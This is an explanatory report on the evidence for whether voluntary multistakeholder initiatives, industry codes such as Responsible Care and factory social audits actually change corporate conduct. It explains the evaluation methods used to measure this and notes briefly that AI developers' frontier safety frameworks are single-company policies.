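# Do multistakeholder voluntary initiatives change corporate behavior? The evidence, and what it implies for AI safety pledges

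## What are these initiatives, and how is their effect measured?

A multistakeholder initiative is a body in which companies and civil society groups, sometimes with governments, jointly set and oversee voluntary standards for business. One of the best known is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which has certified forests since 1993. Companies, environmental groups and social organizations agree on its rules, and producers that pass an outside audit may put its label on their wood. Similar bodies cover palm oil, clothing factories, mines, private security firms and freedom of expression online. All of them aim to make companies treat workers, communities or the environment better than they otherwise would. Membership figures don't show whether the initiatives succeed, because that depends on how the companies would have behaved without them. AI developers have recently made voluntary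 safety pledges too, but these have only a short record, so the longer record of the older initiatives can help in assessing them.

### The initiatives and their relatives

There is no generally agreed definition of a multistakeholder initiative. *The New Regulators* (2017), a catalogue by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, uses a strict one. To qualify, an initiative had to reserve places on its main decision-making body for more than one group (industry, civil society, government or affected communities). It also had to set standards for its members, leave companies free to join or stay out, operate in more than one country, and address a matter of public concern such as human rights or corruption. The catalogue lists 45 initiatives that met all these conditions. "Voluntary" here means that companies choose whether to join, though members may well face mandatory rules. Gilbert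 (2026), in *Multistakeholder initiatives and global governance*, uses a broader definition that covers voluntary collaborations toward social or environmental goals generally, so a discussion forum could also count.

The choice of definition greatly affects the count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, searched the sustainability disclosures of the 500 largest listed companies. Its report *Government involvement in sustainability initiatives* lists 1,078 "sustainability initiatives", about 24 times the stricter count. The list includes schemes that industry or government runs alone, and many that offer only training or guidance. Only about 39% of the listed initiatives assess or certify anyone. The trends differ too. The OECD's total roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, while the stricter catalogue contains only three initiatives founded in the five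 years before its publication. Part of the OECD's growth may be an artifact of its method, since companies writing in the 2020s seldom mention schemes that ended in the 2000s.

In a multistakeholder initiative, companies share decisions with outsiders. The Canadian branch of the FSC, for example, has a board of eight people who represent four chambers (Aboriginal peoples, economic, environmental and social), according to The Conversation's *How businesses can collaboratively walk the talk on social and economic challenges*. An industry code is a voluntary standard that companies or their trade association write and run alone, so outsiders have no vote on what it requires or who has broken it. A single company's policy is narrower still, because the company sets the terms for itself and its suppliers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *The brand I consider buying claims to be sweatshop-free*, written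 from a campaigner's side, points out that nobody can enforce such a policy in court. The frontier safety frameworks of AI developers, their published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models, are single-company policies in this sense.

An enforceable brand agreement is a contract that companies sign voluntarily but that then binds them legally. The U.S. Department of Labor cites the 2021 International Accord, a pact on building and fire safety between clothing brands, South Asian garment unions and two global union federations. It grew out of an agreement that unions and brands negotiated after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. LSE's *Enforceable brand agreements* (2024) compares such contracts to collective bargaining because the unions hold a veto equal to the brands' and disputes go to binding arbitration. In an ordinary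 initiative, a member that breaks the rules risks expulsion at worst, and can also leave.

A law differs from all of these because it binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. The two sometimes overlap. Governments own, commissioned or help to govern 30% of the initiatives on the OECD list, and a little over 15% have some recognition in legislation. The European Union's rules on conflict minerals, for instance, let schemes apply for official recognition as a way for importers to meet their duties. The OECD nonetheless warns that taking part in even a credible initiative does not guarantee that a company will act responsibly.

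The OECD traces the first documented sustainability initiative to the late 1920s, and West Germany launched its voluntary Blue Angel label in 1979. In the 1990s, campaigners stirred public anger by exposing sweatshops and the destruction of forests, but governments did not respond with binding international rules. Abbott, in *Strengthening international regulation through transnational new governance*, attributes the new private standards to the failure of treaties and intergovernmental bodies to regulate international business adequately. In clothing, according to Miedema's *Binding Brands to Create Change* (2020), exposés led to company codes, the codes led to an industry of auditors, and initiatives then formed to align and oversee the codes. Some large campaign organizations that had attacked companies from outside began drafting standards with them. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose*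 (2020) describes the resulting initiatives as a compromise between no regulation and mandatory regulation.

Initiatives based on that compromise soon appeared in most of the troubled industries. The Ethical Trading Initiative and the Fair Labor Association deal with working conditions in consumer goods, and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil deals with plantations. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which includes governments among its members, promotes disclosure in oil, gas and mining. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights address how mining and energy companies guard their sites, and the Global Network Initiative covers technology companies. Banking and health care had no such industry-specific initiative when the 2017 catalogue was published.

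### From signature to outcome

Saying that an initiative "worked" can mean four different things. A clothing brand, for example, might sign a standard. It might then adopt procedures, such as a policy for suppliers, a committee, and a contract with an auditing firm. It might change its conduct, say by no longer placing rush orders that a factory can fill only with forced overtime. Finally, the outcome for people might change, if workers in that factory go home earlier. Any of these steps can happen without the next. The brand's change in conduct may not help workers if the factory replaces its orders with those of a less scrupulous customer.

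Disclosures by the 10,000 largest listed companies show roughly how far companies get along this path. OECD's *How are companies implementing due diligence for responsible business conduct* (2026) reports that 69% of them have a public commitment on at least one of seven issues, including forced labor, corruption and greenhouse gas emissions. About 60% have a board-level or senior committee for sustainability, and just under half use environmental or human rights criteria to choose suppliers. Only 16% to 18% report evaluating whether their suppliers pose a risk on those criteria. A companion summary, OECD's *Large companies need to turn commitments to responsible business conduct into action* (2026), covers the last steps, where 7% build their social policies into purchasing and 3% disclose any improvement in health and safety in their supply chains.

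These figures describe companies in general, not members of initiatives specifically, and they are based on what companies publish, which may omit or overstate what they do. Even the 3% counts disclosures, not safer workplaces. Still, the drop from 69% to 7% is too large for anyone to treat a commitment as a proxy for conduct.

Initiatives themselves tend to report members, audits and certified hectares. Membership figures show only how many organizations have signed up. A social audit is a private inspection of a workplace against a labor or safety code, and the buyer or the supplier usually pays for it. An initiative can report ten thousand of these inspections even if inspectors missed the worst abuses or managers ignored the findings.

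Certification is a third party's confirmation that a producer or site meets a standard, so the number of certified hectares carries some information about conduct, provided the auditors were competent and honest. But it doesn't show whether conduct changed. If the best-run forests in a country apply first, the certified area can grow by millions of hectares without any change in logging practices. MSI Integrity found that initiatives regularly present their scale as proof of their impact. Romero, Sills and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the impacts of Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification*, observe that some timber buyers may not care whether certification improved a forest's management, as long as the forest is well managed. For these buyers, the label is accurate even if the scheme has achieved nothing.

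### Estimating an effect

The effect of an initiative is the difference between what happened and what would have happened to the same companies or places without it. Evaluators call what would have happened the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, since a forest cannot be both certified and uncertified in the same year, so every evaluation method is a way to find a substitute for it.

Uncertified forests are usually a poor comparison for certified ones because of selection bias. The companies or sites that join tend to differ from the rest before they join. Romero and colleagues note that the factors that lead managers to seek certification, and allow them to get it, probably also affect what happens to the forest. For example, a remote concession with a solvent owner is easier to certify and would have kept more of its trees anyway. In Tanzania, evaluators found lighter logging in certified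 community forests than in others, but could not rule out that each site's logging history explained the difference. Comparing the same forest before and after certification does not solve the problem either, because timber prices, governments and law enforcement change over the same years.

Suppose, as an invented example, that certified forests in some country lose 2% of their trees a year and uncertified forests lose 5%. Some or all of that gap of 3 percentage points may have existed before any forest was certified, so crediting it to certification requires checking the earlier rates.

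| Invented figures | Annual loss before | Annual loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified forests | 2.5% | 2% | −0.5 points |
| Uncertified forests | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Gap between them | 2.5 points | 3 points | 0.5 points |

Most of the gap existed before certification. Difference-in-differences takes the change among participants and subtracts the change among non-participants over the same period. Here that is −0.5 minus 0, a reduction of half a point, which is a sixth of the advertised figure. In 100,000 hectares of certified forest, that is 500 hectares saved each year rather than 3,000, though it still cuts the certified forests' own rate of loss by a fifth. If the uncertified forests had also improved by half a point, to 4.5%, the estimated effect would be zero, even though a simple comparison would still favor the certified forests by 2.5 points.

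Difference-in-differences assumes that without the initiative both groups would have changed by the same amount, which the data cannot fully confirm. Checking whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years helps, but it doesn't show that they would have continued to do so. The assumption can fail simply because the groups start at different rates. If rising crop prices doubled the rate of forest loss everywhere in the invented country, certified forests would go from 2.5% to 5% and uncertified ones from 5% to 10%. The calculation would then wrongly credit certification with a 2.5-point reduction in loss.

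Matching addresses selection more directly. The evaluator pairs each participant with a non-participant that was similar beforehand, for instance in size, slope, distance from a road and past clearing, and discards the rest. But evaluators can match only on characteristics that someone has recorded. In one Indonesian study that Romero and colleagues discuss, researchers compared three certified logging concessions with six nearby uncertified ones that were similar in area, forest structure and terrain. They had no measure of how each company had managed its land in earlier decades, which may have mattered more than any of the characteristics they matched. Many of the better evaluations therefore combine methods, first matching participants with non-participants and then comparing changes.

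When a scheme covers one region or country and no single place outside it is similar enough for comparison, evaluators can use synthetic control. They take a weighted average of several places outside the scheme, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracks the treated region in the years before the scheme began. The estimated effect is the difference between the region and this average after the scheme starts. The method needs a long record from before the start, and it fails if some other shock, such as a new law, hits only the treated region at about the same time.

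A randomized trial avoids selection bias by using a lottery to decide who takes part. Participants and non-participants then differ beforehand only by chance, and in a large enough sample those differences average out. Voluntary initiatives are hard to randomize because companies decide for themselves whether to join, although an initiative with more applicants than places could draw lots for who goes first. Trials remain uncommon in conservation. Romero and colleagues add that nobody planned for a rigorous evaluation when the FSC was designed, so baseline data were never gathered, and that supporters of certification inside donor agencies may be reluctant to have it independently tested.

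Spillovers, which are effects on companies or places outside the initiative, complicate every one of these designs. The usual worry is that harm moves instead of stopping. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) cites research that found some clearing in Guatemala shifted to land next to newer community-run forest concessions, though the concessions saved more carbon than this shift released. Displacement reduces an initiative's true benefit. If the neighboring land is the comparison group, displacement also raises losses there and makes the initiative look better than it is. Spillovers can also be beneficial, as when neighbors copy the improved practice, but the comparison group then improves too and the evaluator will understate the effect.

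### Which schemes have strong evidence

Much of the careful research is on forest certification, largely because satellites photograph both certified and uncertified land year after year. Researchers can therefore measure clearing without visiting the forest or asking its owner. They have the same advantage where a public agency already records the outcome for members and non-members, as some agencies do for industrial pollution or accidents. No comparable record shows whether supervisors threaten workers who join a union, so researchers need access to the factory and the trust of people who may lose their jobs for talking.

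Even for forests, there is little strong evidence. Doswald and colleagues, reviewing research for the Green Climate Fund, an international climate finance body, started with a map of 305 studies of forest conservation. Five studies of certification in developing countries met their standard for causal evidence, compared with 24 on land rights reforms. The five studies' results conflicted, their measures were too different to pool, and only one looked at human welfare, which it measured by malnutrition. Evaluations of certified palm oil have had many of the same problems.

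There is less evidence outside farming and forestry. MSI Integrity calls the evidence on initiatives for government transparency sparse, and describes growing doubt in the literature about whether voluntary standards and audits improve working conditions. On food policy, *A qualitative analysis of multistakeholder initiatives in the global food system* (van der Akker, 2024) relies on case studies, which have repeatedly found that commitments were weak and that companies kept them inconsistently. Much academic writing does not try to measure effects. *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability* (2019), a review of the field, notes that many articles do little more than describe how an initiative is governed.

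A single case report can refute a general claim, as when a fire at an audited factory shows that audits don't guarantee safety. It can also make a causal explanation credible in one instance by carefully reconstructing who decided what, and when. But case reports can't establish how often initiatives fail. Investigators are more likely to study disasters than uneventful compliance, so a collection of case reports probably overstates the failure rate by an unknown amount.

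So "no evidence of effect" can mean either that nobody has looked or that researchers studied too few cases to detect anything short of a dramatic change. The Indonesian comparison of three concessions with six found no discernible effect on carbon emissions from logging, but a study of nine concessions could easily miss a moderate effect. In the invented country, a small study might estimate the effect of certification as somewhere between a rise in forest loss of 1 point a year and a fall of 2 points. Because that range includes zero, the researchers would report no statistically significant effect, even though the range also includes the true saving of half a point and savings four times as large. Evidence of no effect would be a range so narrow around zero that any effect within it would be too small to matter. Getting such a range takes many sites, good baseline data and a credible comparison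 group.

MSI Integrity concluded in 2020 that the initiatives had failed as protectors of human rights. The scarcity of favorable studies would not be enough to support that conclusion, but it is also based on the initiatives' weak rules and on documented abuses at sites they had certified. The initiatives are also partly responsible for the scarcity. Of the twenty oldest in MSI Integrity's database, only five had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect at any time in the preceding five years.

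## Do companies improve when an industry code carries no penalties?

Responsible Care is the US chemical industry's code of conduct on health, safety and the environment. The companies' trade association wrote and runs it, so it is not a multistakeholder initiative, but it is the best-measured case of a pledge that companies could break without any real penalty. American chemical plants above a modest size must report their toxic releases to the government every year, whether or not their owners belong to the program, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

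### A code written for public opinion

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could lose public trust because of a competitor's accident.

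Canadian producers had already devised a program, Responsible Care, in response to such distrust. In September 1988 the Public Perception Committee of the main US trade body proposed adopting it, and the board agreed unanimously, according to the meeting's minutes (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1988). The board also discussed a plan to cut toxic releases. The chairman concluded that the plan should respond to public concerns but "avoid industry-wide numerical goals", and that it might work best as a code within Responsible Care.

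The codes that followed contain more than 100 management practices and no emission limits. Under the *Pollution Prevention Code*, senior managers must commit to "ongoing reductions" in releases, but each company decides how large they will be. King and Lenox point out that a program to use less office paper could count.

Every member of the association had to adopt the code. Members graded their own progress each year in a report that their chief executive signed. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by its own account it never did. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish one another. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how peer pressure increased over time. From 1996 a board committee learned which companies were lagging and urged them to do more, and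 some of those companies reportedly resigned. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of the code and share the ranking with them.

### Would members learn or hide?

King and Lenox tested two rival theories of what such a code does. Under the hopeful theory, penalties are unnecessary because companies influence one another. Executives whose plants lag are embarrassed in front of their peers, and managers gradually absorb the code's values. Companies also share cheap ways they have found to cut pollution at the association's many workshops.

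The pessimistic theory starts from free-riding, or enjoying a shared benefit without helping to pay for it. If a company spends $10 million on cleaner equipment, it bears the whole cost, but all of the association's 180 or so members share in the better public image, including those that spent nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the spending to others. A heavy polluter also has a reason to join for protection. After an accident, it can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Once campaigners and regulators ease off, it can also do less than it would have done outside the association.

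Heavy polluters might want to join either to learn or to hide, so finding many of them among the members would not show which theory is right. The theories differ on what members do after they join.

### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox took their data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register kept by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

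A simple total of pounds released would treat arsenic and rubbing alcohol alike. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the quantity at which an accidental spill requires emergency action. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. A facility's emissions in a given year are then

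E = Σ w<sub>c</sub> e<sub>c</sub>

where e<sub>c</sub> is the number of pounds of chemical c that the facility released and w<sub>c</sub> is the chemical's weight. The next step was to estimate what a facility of that size, in that line of business, would normally emit in that year. The gap between actual and expected emissions is the facility's relative performance. Because the register has no output figures, King and Lenox measured size by the number of employees.

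The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, as one would expect of firms with a large stake in the industry's reputation. They also emitted more than comparable companies in the same line of business, and they tended to be in more polluting lines of business.

From 1990 on, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for size, visibility and existing emissions, but not after they also controlled for every fixed trait of each company. That stricter method can estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that membership made companies worse, but they found no sign that it made them better.

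They also compared the years before and after the code began. After adjustments, non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher in 1990–96 than in 1987–89, while members' was only about 2 points higher. One possible explanation is that the code drew campaigners' attention to the companies outside it, which pushed those companies to improve and made members look worse by comparison. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than others and so looked dirtier than they were.

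King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. They cite the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which twice reported its findings about a member to the federal regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. The contrast is suggestive, but nuclear operators were also fewer and faced less competition, and either difference could have made cooperation easier.

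### Correcting for who joins

If companies joined because they were finding it hard to cut pollution, slow improvement among members may reflect those difficulties rather than the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised this objection to the earlier work and tried to overcome it with instrumental variables. An instrument is a factor that affects whether a company joins and affects its pollution only through that decision.

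Their main instruments were the characteristics of a company's other plants. Suppose, in their example, that local political pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for the whole company, since it has already done some of the work. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If plants like the Louisiana one turn out cleaner when their sister plants are under pressure, membership is the likely cause. They also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed, because many of those companies had joined for its lobbying and other services.

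This reasoning fails if companies copy cleaner technology from one plant to another, because pressure in New Jersey would then lead to cleaner plants in Louisiana even without the code. The statistical checks showed no sign of this, but such checks cannot rule it out.

In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants had about 5% more toxic air pollution per employee than equivalent plants outside the program. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. This is close to real evidence of no benefit, since even a 2% reduction is small. Without the correction for selection, the difference was about 25%, and most of that came from the kind of company that joined.

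In the version published in 2013, which covers more plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. This estimate is above the range in the early version, so the size of any harm depends heavily on the sample and the model. Neither version contains evidence of an average improvement, consistent with King and Lenox.

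The early version gives the hopeful theory slight support. The code's estimated effect was better at the dirtiest plants, where shared know-how should help most, but the reduction in pollution was statistically significant at only about 1% of members' plants.

### Changes that emissions data miss

Pollution prevention was only one of six codes, and companies alarmed by Bhopal may have cared more about the one on process safety. The same two economists examined accidents between 1988 and 2001 in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%, which implies a drop from about 4.3 to 1.3.

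The economists used regulatory pressure on a company over pollution as the instrument for that estimate. A company that tightens its operations to satisfy pollution inspectors may well prevent some accidents too, in which case the estimate is too high. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even so, they put the avoided losses at $180 million a year. This is the best evidence in the code's favor, and it comes from the period when the association imposed no penalties. Companies may be less tempted to free-ride on accident prevention because an explosion wrecks their own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

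Nash summarizes 1995 interviews at 16 mid-sized companies, which had taken up the code unevenly. Some said it did little beyond making them document what they already did, while others described a new way of thinking. Yet all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short, even though the association imposed no such penalty on its own members.

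### Outside auditors

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require third-party certification. Debra Phillips, who managed the program, explained in 2006 that it did so because performance had leveled off in some areas and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. The law had also caught up with much of the program, and the share of its requirements that went beyond US regulation fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002. Some members objected that audits would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and that nobody had shown that management systems improve performance.

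Certification formally began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They check that the company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and tracking progress, but they do not hold it to any level of emissions, so a plant can pass while polluting more than its neighbors. The association also began requiring members to report performance data for publication on its website.

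Two groups of researchers have used difference-in-differences to measure the effect, comparing members' plants with other chemical plants. In a preliminary 2013 draft of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found that emissions had been falling in both groups of plants for years, with hints of an extra decline among members in 2009 and 2010. In the final version (2019), which uses data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, the average effect on emissions is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

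*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect of certification on the likelihood or severity of accidents. This is consistent with the earlier finding that membership prevented accidents, because the study tested whether certification had any effect beyond that of membership.

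These results suggest that outside audits alone do not fix a weak code. But they are a poor test of King and Lenox's proposal, which called for outsiders who could both judge a company's performance and penalize it. The new auditors judged management systems rather than performance, and the association still set no penalty for high emissions.

### The industry's own account

By contrast, the American Chemistry Council's *Environmental, Health, Safety & Security* describes the long-term fall in the industry's toxic releases as evidence of its "dramatic improvement in environmental performance". King and Lenox also found that the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions dropped by nearly 50% over their study period.

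Much of that would probably have happened without Responsible Care. Emissions also fell among non-members and in other industries. According to EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting and the 2001 Public Data Release* (2018), the industries that had reported from the start had together cut their releases by 54.5% by 2001. That figure counts unweighted pounds and covers more years, so the comparison with the chemical industry is rough, but it gives no reason to think chemical companies were exceptional. The Clean Air Act also required many plants to install better pollution controls, whether or not their owners had joined a voluntary program.

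Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the code's members had no advantage over non-members in cutting toxic air pollution, once they compared plants of similar size and business that had polluted similarly the year before. Without that adjustment, pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members between 1990 and 2000, and by only 2.6% among non-members. But members' plants averaged about three times as much of this pollution per employee over the whole study, so they had more to cut. A few very dirty plants can also dominate averages like these.

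Recent figures are no easier to interpret. The association's fact sheet *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) shows members' hazardous air pollutants up 2% since 2017, with 14% more facilities reporting. The 2025 edition shows them down 6% since 2017. The association mentions changes in the scope of its data in *Protecting the Environment*, which may partly explain the difference. The measure for sulfur oxides also changed, from a 45% cut in emissions to a 39% cut in emissions intensity, which can fall even while total emissions rise. Neither edition has figures for plants outside the program.

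## Why did factory audits miss deadly hazards and labor abuse?

From 2005, the American chemical industry brought in auditors who looked mainly at management systems. Social auditors in clothing, toy and electronics factories are supposed to check the conditions themselves, such as whether the exits open, how long people work and whether any workers are under age. The industry itself estimates that companies spend at least $300 million a year on these inspections. Yet some of the worst factory disasters of the past two decades happened at sites that social auditors had visited.

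### How an audit works

An audit usually starts with a buyer, such as a clothing brand, whose code of conduct covers wages, hours, safety and child labor. An auditing firm sends one or more people to check whether a supplier follows the code, and what they look at depends on their checklist. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes the checklist used by one of the world's largest auditing firms. Its safety part had seven items on emergency preparedness, five on fire safety, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor, but no group of items on whether the building was sound. Audits also tend to leave out the buyer's own behavior. If a brand pays too little or demands goods too fast, the auditor may record the resulting overtime but not its cause.

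The supplier often has to pay for its own inspection. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites a study of one large supplier to 70 brands. In nearly half the cases, the brand made the factory pay for the audit, at $645 to $3,700 each. Human Rights Watch also interviewed 20 current or former auditors and 23 people from suppliers and brands. The owner of one auditing firm said that suppliers ask around to find out whether an auditor is "strict or flexible", and hint that a flexible one could get 50 or 100 more audits. Brands may also want the factory to pass, because they want the goods. One auditor failed a factory for paying less than the minimum wage and later learned that the brand had hired a different firm.

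Factories often know the date of an audit, or at least the range of possible dates, and managers can use the notice to fix problems or hide them. Consultants will prepare false payrolls, coach workers on their answers, and have blocked exits cleared and doors unlocked for the day. Riles (2021), in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, calls the analysis of this trade in China one of the most compelling parts of a book by Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University. Short and colleagues found that surprise visits turned up only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps this is because a factory that keeps a second set of books has it ready on any day.

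Auditors typically spend a day or two on site and must cover everything from wages to fire extinguishers. Nova (2024), head of the labor monitoring group Worker Rights Consortium, points out in *Testimony before the Congressional Executive Commission on China* that the United States divides this work among several agencies with specialized staff. Nova says the people who audited Bangladesh's clothing factories had no meaningful training in fire or structural hazards. More thorough audits are possible but expensive. An auditor told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers.

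Interviews with workers usually take place inside the factory. Workers know that after a bad audit the factory may lose orders and they may lose their jobs, so even those who suffer abuse have a reason to keep quiet. When workers in Thailand and Myanmar told one auditor that they did no overtime, the auditor would ask whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday, to find out indirectly whether they had worked that day. Interviews outside the factory are safer, but only 10% of 250 fashion brands surveyed in 2020 reported that their audits included them. Some victims have already left by the time an auditor arrives. In Indonesia, an auditor heard that managers were ending the contracts of pregnant workers, but could not confirm it well enough to put it in the report.

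Findings can also be left out of the report. An auditor in Myanmar submitted more than 20 findings to a supervisor, who sent back a report with nine and explained that the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor found that a factory in Thailand was making workers take pregnancy tests, and the lead auditor told them to put that in an email instead of the report. The finished report normally goes only to the client, so workers cannot point out what is wrong with it.

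An audit ends with a corrective action plan, which lists what the factory should fix. Auditors can recommend repairs but cannot order them, and the factory or its buyers have to pay for them. At eight Malaysian garment factories, the investigative group Transparentem found signs of forced labor, including migrant workers who were paying off recruitment fees. It contacted 46 brands that bought from the factories. Thirty-four agreed to work on a remedy, but only eight put money toward repaying the workers.

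Human Rights Watch spoke to people who were willing to talk, so their accounts cannot show how often each failure occurs. But these people were experienced insiders, many with more than a decade in the trade, and they agreed closely on how it works.

### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that the nonprofit Social Accountability International oversees. A local subcontractor, not RINA, had inspected the factory, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* by ECCHR, a legal group that works with the victims' families.

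SA8000 covers safety, so checking for fire hazards was part of the auditors' job. Short and colleagues note that locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers, and that both clearly violated the standard. Auditors did not need engineering training to spot either one. A manager could have unlocked the exits on the day of the audit, but the bars on the windows would have been harder to hide.

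After the fire, Social Accountability International investigated the subcontractor's work, arranged unannounced fire inspections at its certified factories in Pakistan and temporarily stopped issuing certificates. RINA met lawyers for 180 affected families but ruled out compensation. Worker representatives later filed a complaint against RINA in Italy.

Rana Plaza, an eight-story building in Bangladesh that housed five garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparel, using the procedures of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a program run by a business association. According to Human Rights Watch, TÜV Rheinland told critics that these procedures did not cover fire and building safety.

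The reply plausibly describes the checklist, since judging whether a building can bear its load requires a structural engineer. But Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019) reports that the audit described the building as being of "good construction quality". An auditor who has not assessed the structure has no basis for that remark, and it may well reassure buyers who read it. The report adds that another firm, Bureau Veritas, audited a second factory in the building and overlooked several obvious building violations.

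The audit's limited scope doesn't explain everything critics say it missed. In 2016, survivors and human rights groups complained to the German office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They said TÜV's auditors had failed to detect child labor and violations of workers' right to organize, which social audits ordinarily cover. After two years, the office issued a report raising concerns about auditors' technical expertise, their methods and how they are paid.

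Inspections of a whole industry are better evidence than two disasters of how often audits miss such hazards. After the collapse, specialists inspected more than 1,600 Bangladeshi garment factories under the new safety agreement between brands and unions. By Nova's count, they did not find one factory in a multi-story building that had proper fire exits, although all of these factories had been through social audits.

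### How often the information is false

Kuruvilla and colleagues at Cornell obtained the records of a large auditing company on condition that they not name it. They report in The Conversation that about 45% of 40,458 audits over seven years were based on falsified or unreliable information. In China and India, the share was more than half of 31,652 audits. Those two countries account for over three-quarters of the sample, so the overall figure mostly reflects them. The rate for the other 11 countries combined works out to less than a third. The Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’* gives a rate of 41% for apparel factories alone.

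"Unreliable" here describes the information that factories gave the auditors, not the auditors' honesty. Neither account gives the criteria for calling an audit unreliable, so the 45% is hard to evaluate. The reported results fit deliberate falsification, because the unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Careless bookkeeping should also have made some factories look worse than they were. If the researchers could count only the falsehoods that somebody had noticed, the true share is higher.

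*Are audits effective in reducing risks?* reports that the Cornell group also found the average number of violations "almost unchanged between 2011 and 2018". It was published by Labor Solutions, a company that promotes engaging workers and suppliers as an alternative to policing them. The flat average could mean that seven years of inspections did little to improve conditions. It could also mean that factories improved while auditors got better at detecting problems, or that buyers kept adding new suppliers with bad conditions.

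Asking workers directly avoids this problem. In India, 28% of workers surveyed by ELEVATE, an auditing firm, reported sexual harassment, while 0.8% of its audits recorded inhumane treatment of any kind. In Bangladesh, 30% of surveyed workers said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment, and the corresponding audit figure was 0.18%. The gap is more striking because the surveys count workers while the audits count factories. An audit covers a whole workforce, so it should be more likely to find a case of harassment than an interview with one randomly chosen worker. The surveys and audits may have covered different factories, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. ELEVATE said in 2019 that social audits are not designed to capture harassment or forced labor.

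Repeating a standard audit does not seem to help much with such abuses. In 2015, auditors from several large firms audited the Hansae factory in Vietnam more than 25 times. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, they failed to detect and address the wage theft, forced overtime and firing of pregnant workers that the Worker Rights Consortium later uncovered.

### Who audits and who pays

Auditors also differ in what they record. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one firm conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. They compared each factory with itself over several audits, so permanent differences between factories could not distort the results. The firm assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, not by how bad it expected a factory to be. So if some kinds of team consistently recorded fewer violations, the difference probably came from the team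 rather than the factory.

The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Audits recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer paid. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, perhaps because returning auditors check the same things again or grow friendly with the managers. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded 7% more. Many factories have mostly female workers and male managers, and auditors told the researchers that female workers talked more openly to female auditors.

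Training in auditing skills, such as how to detect a manipulated payroll, also raised the number of violations recorded. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses would record about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. Experience raised the number of violations recorded, but by less with each additional year.

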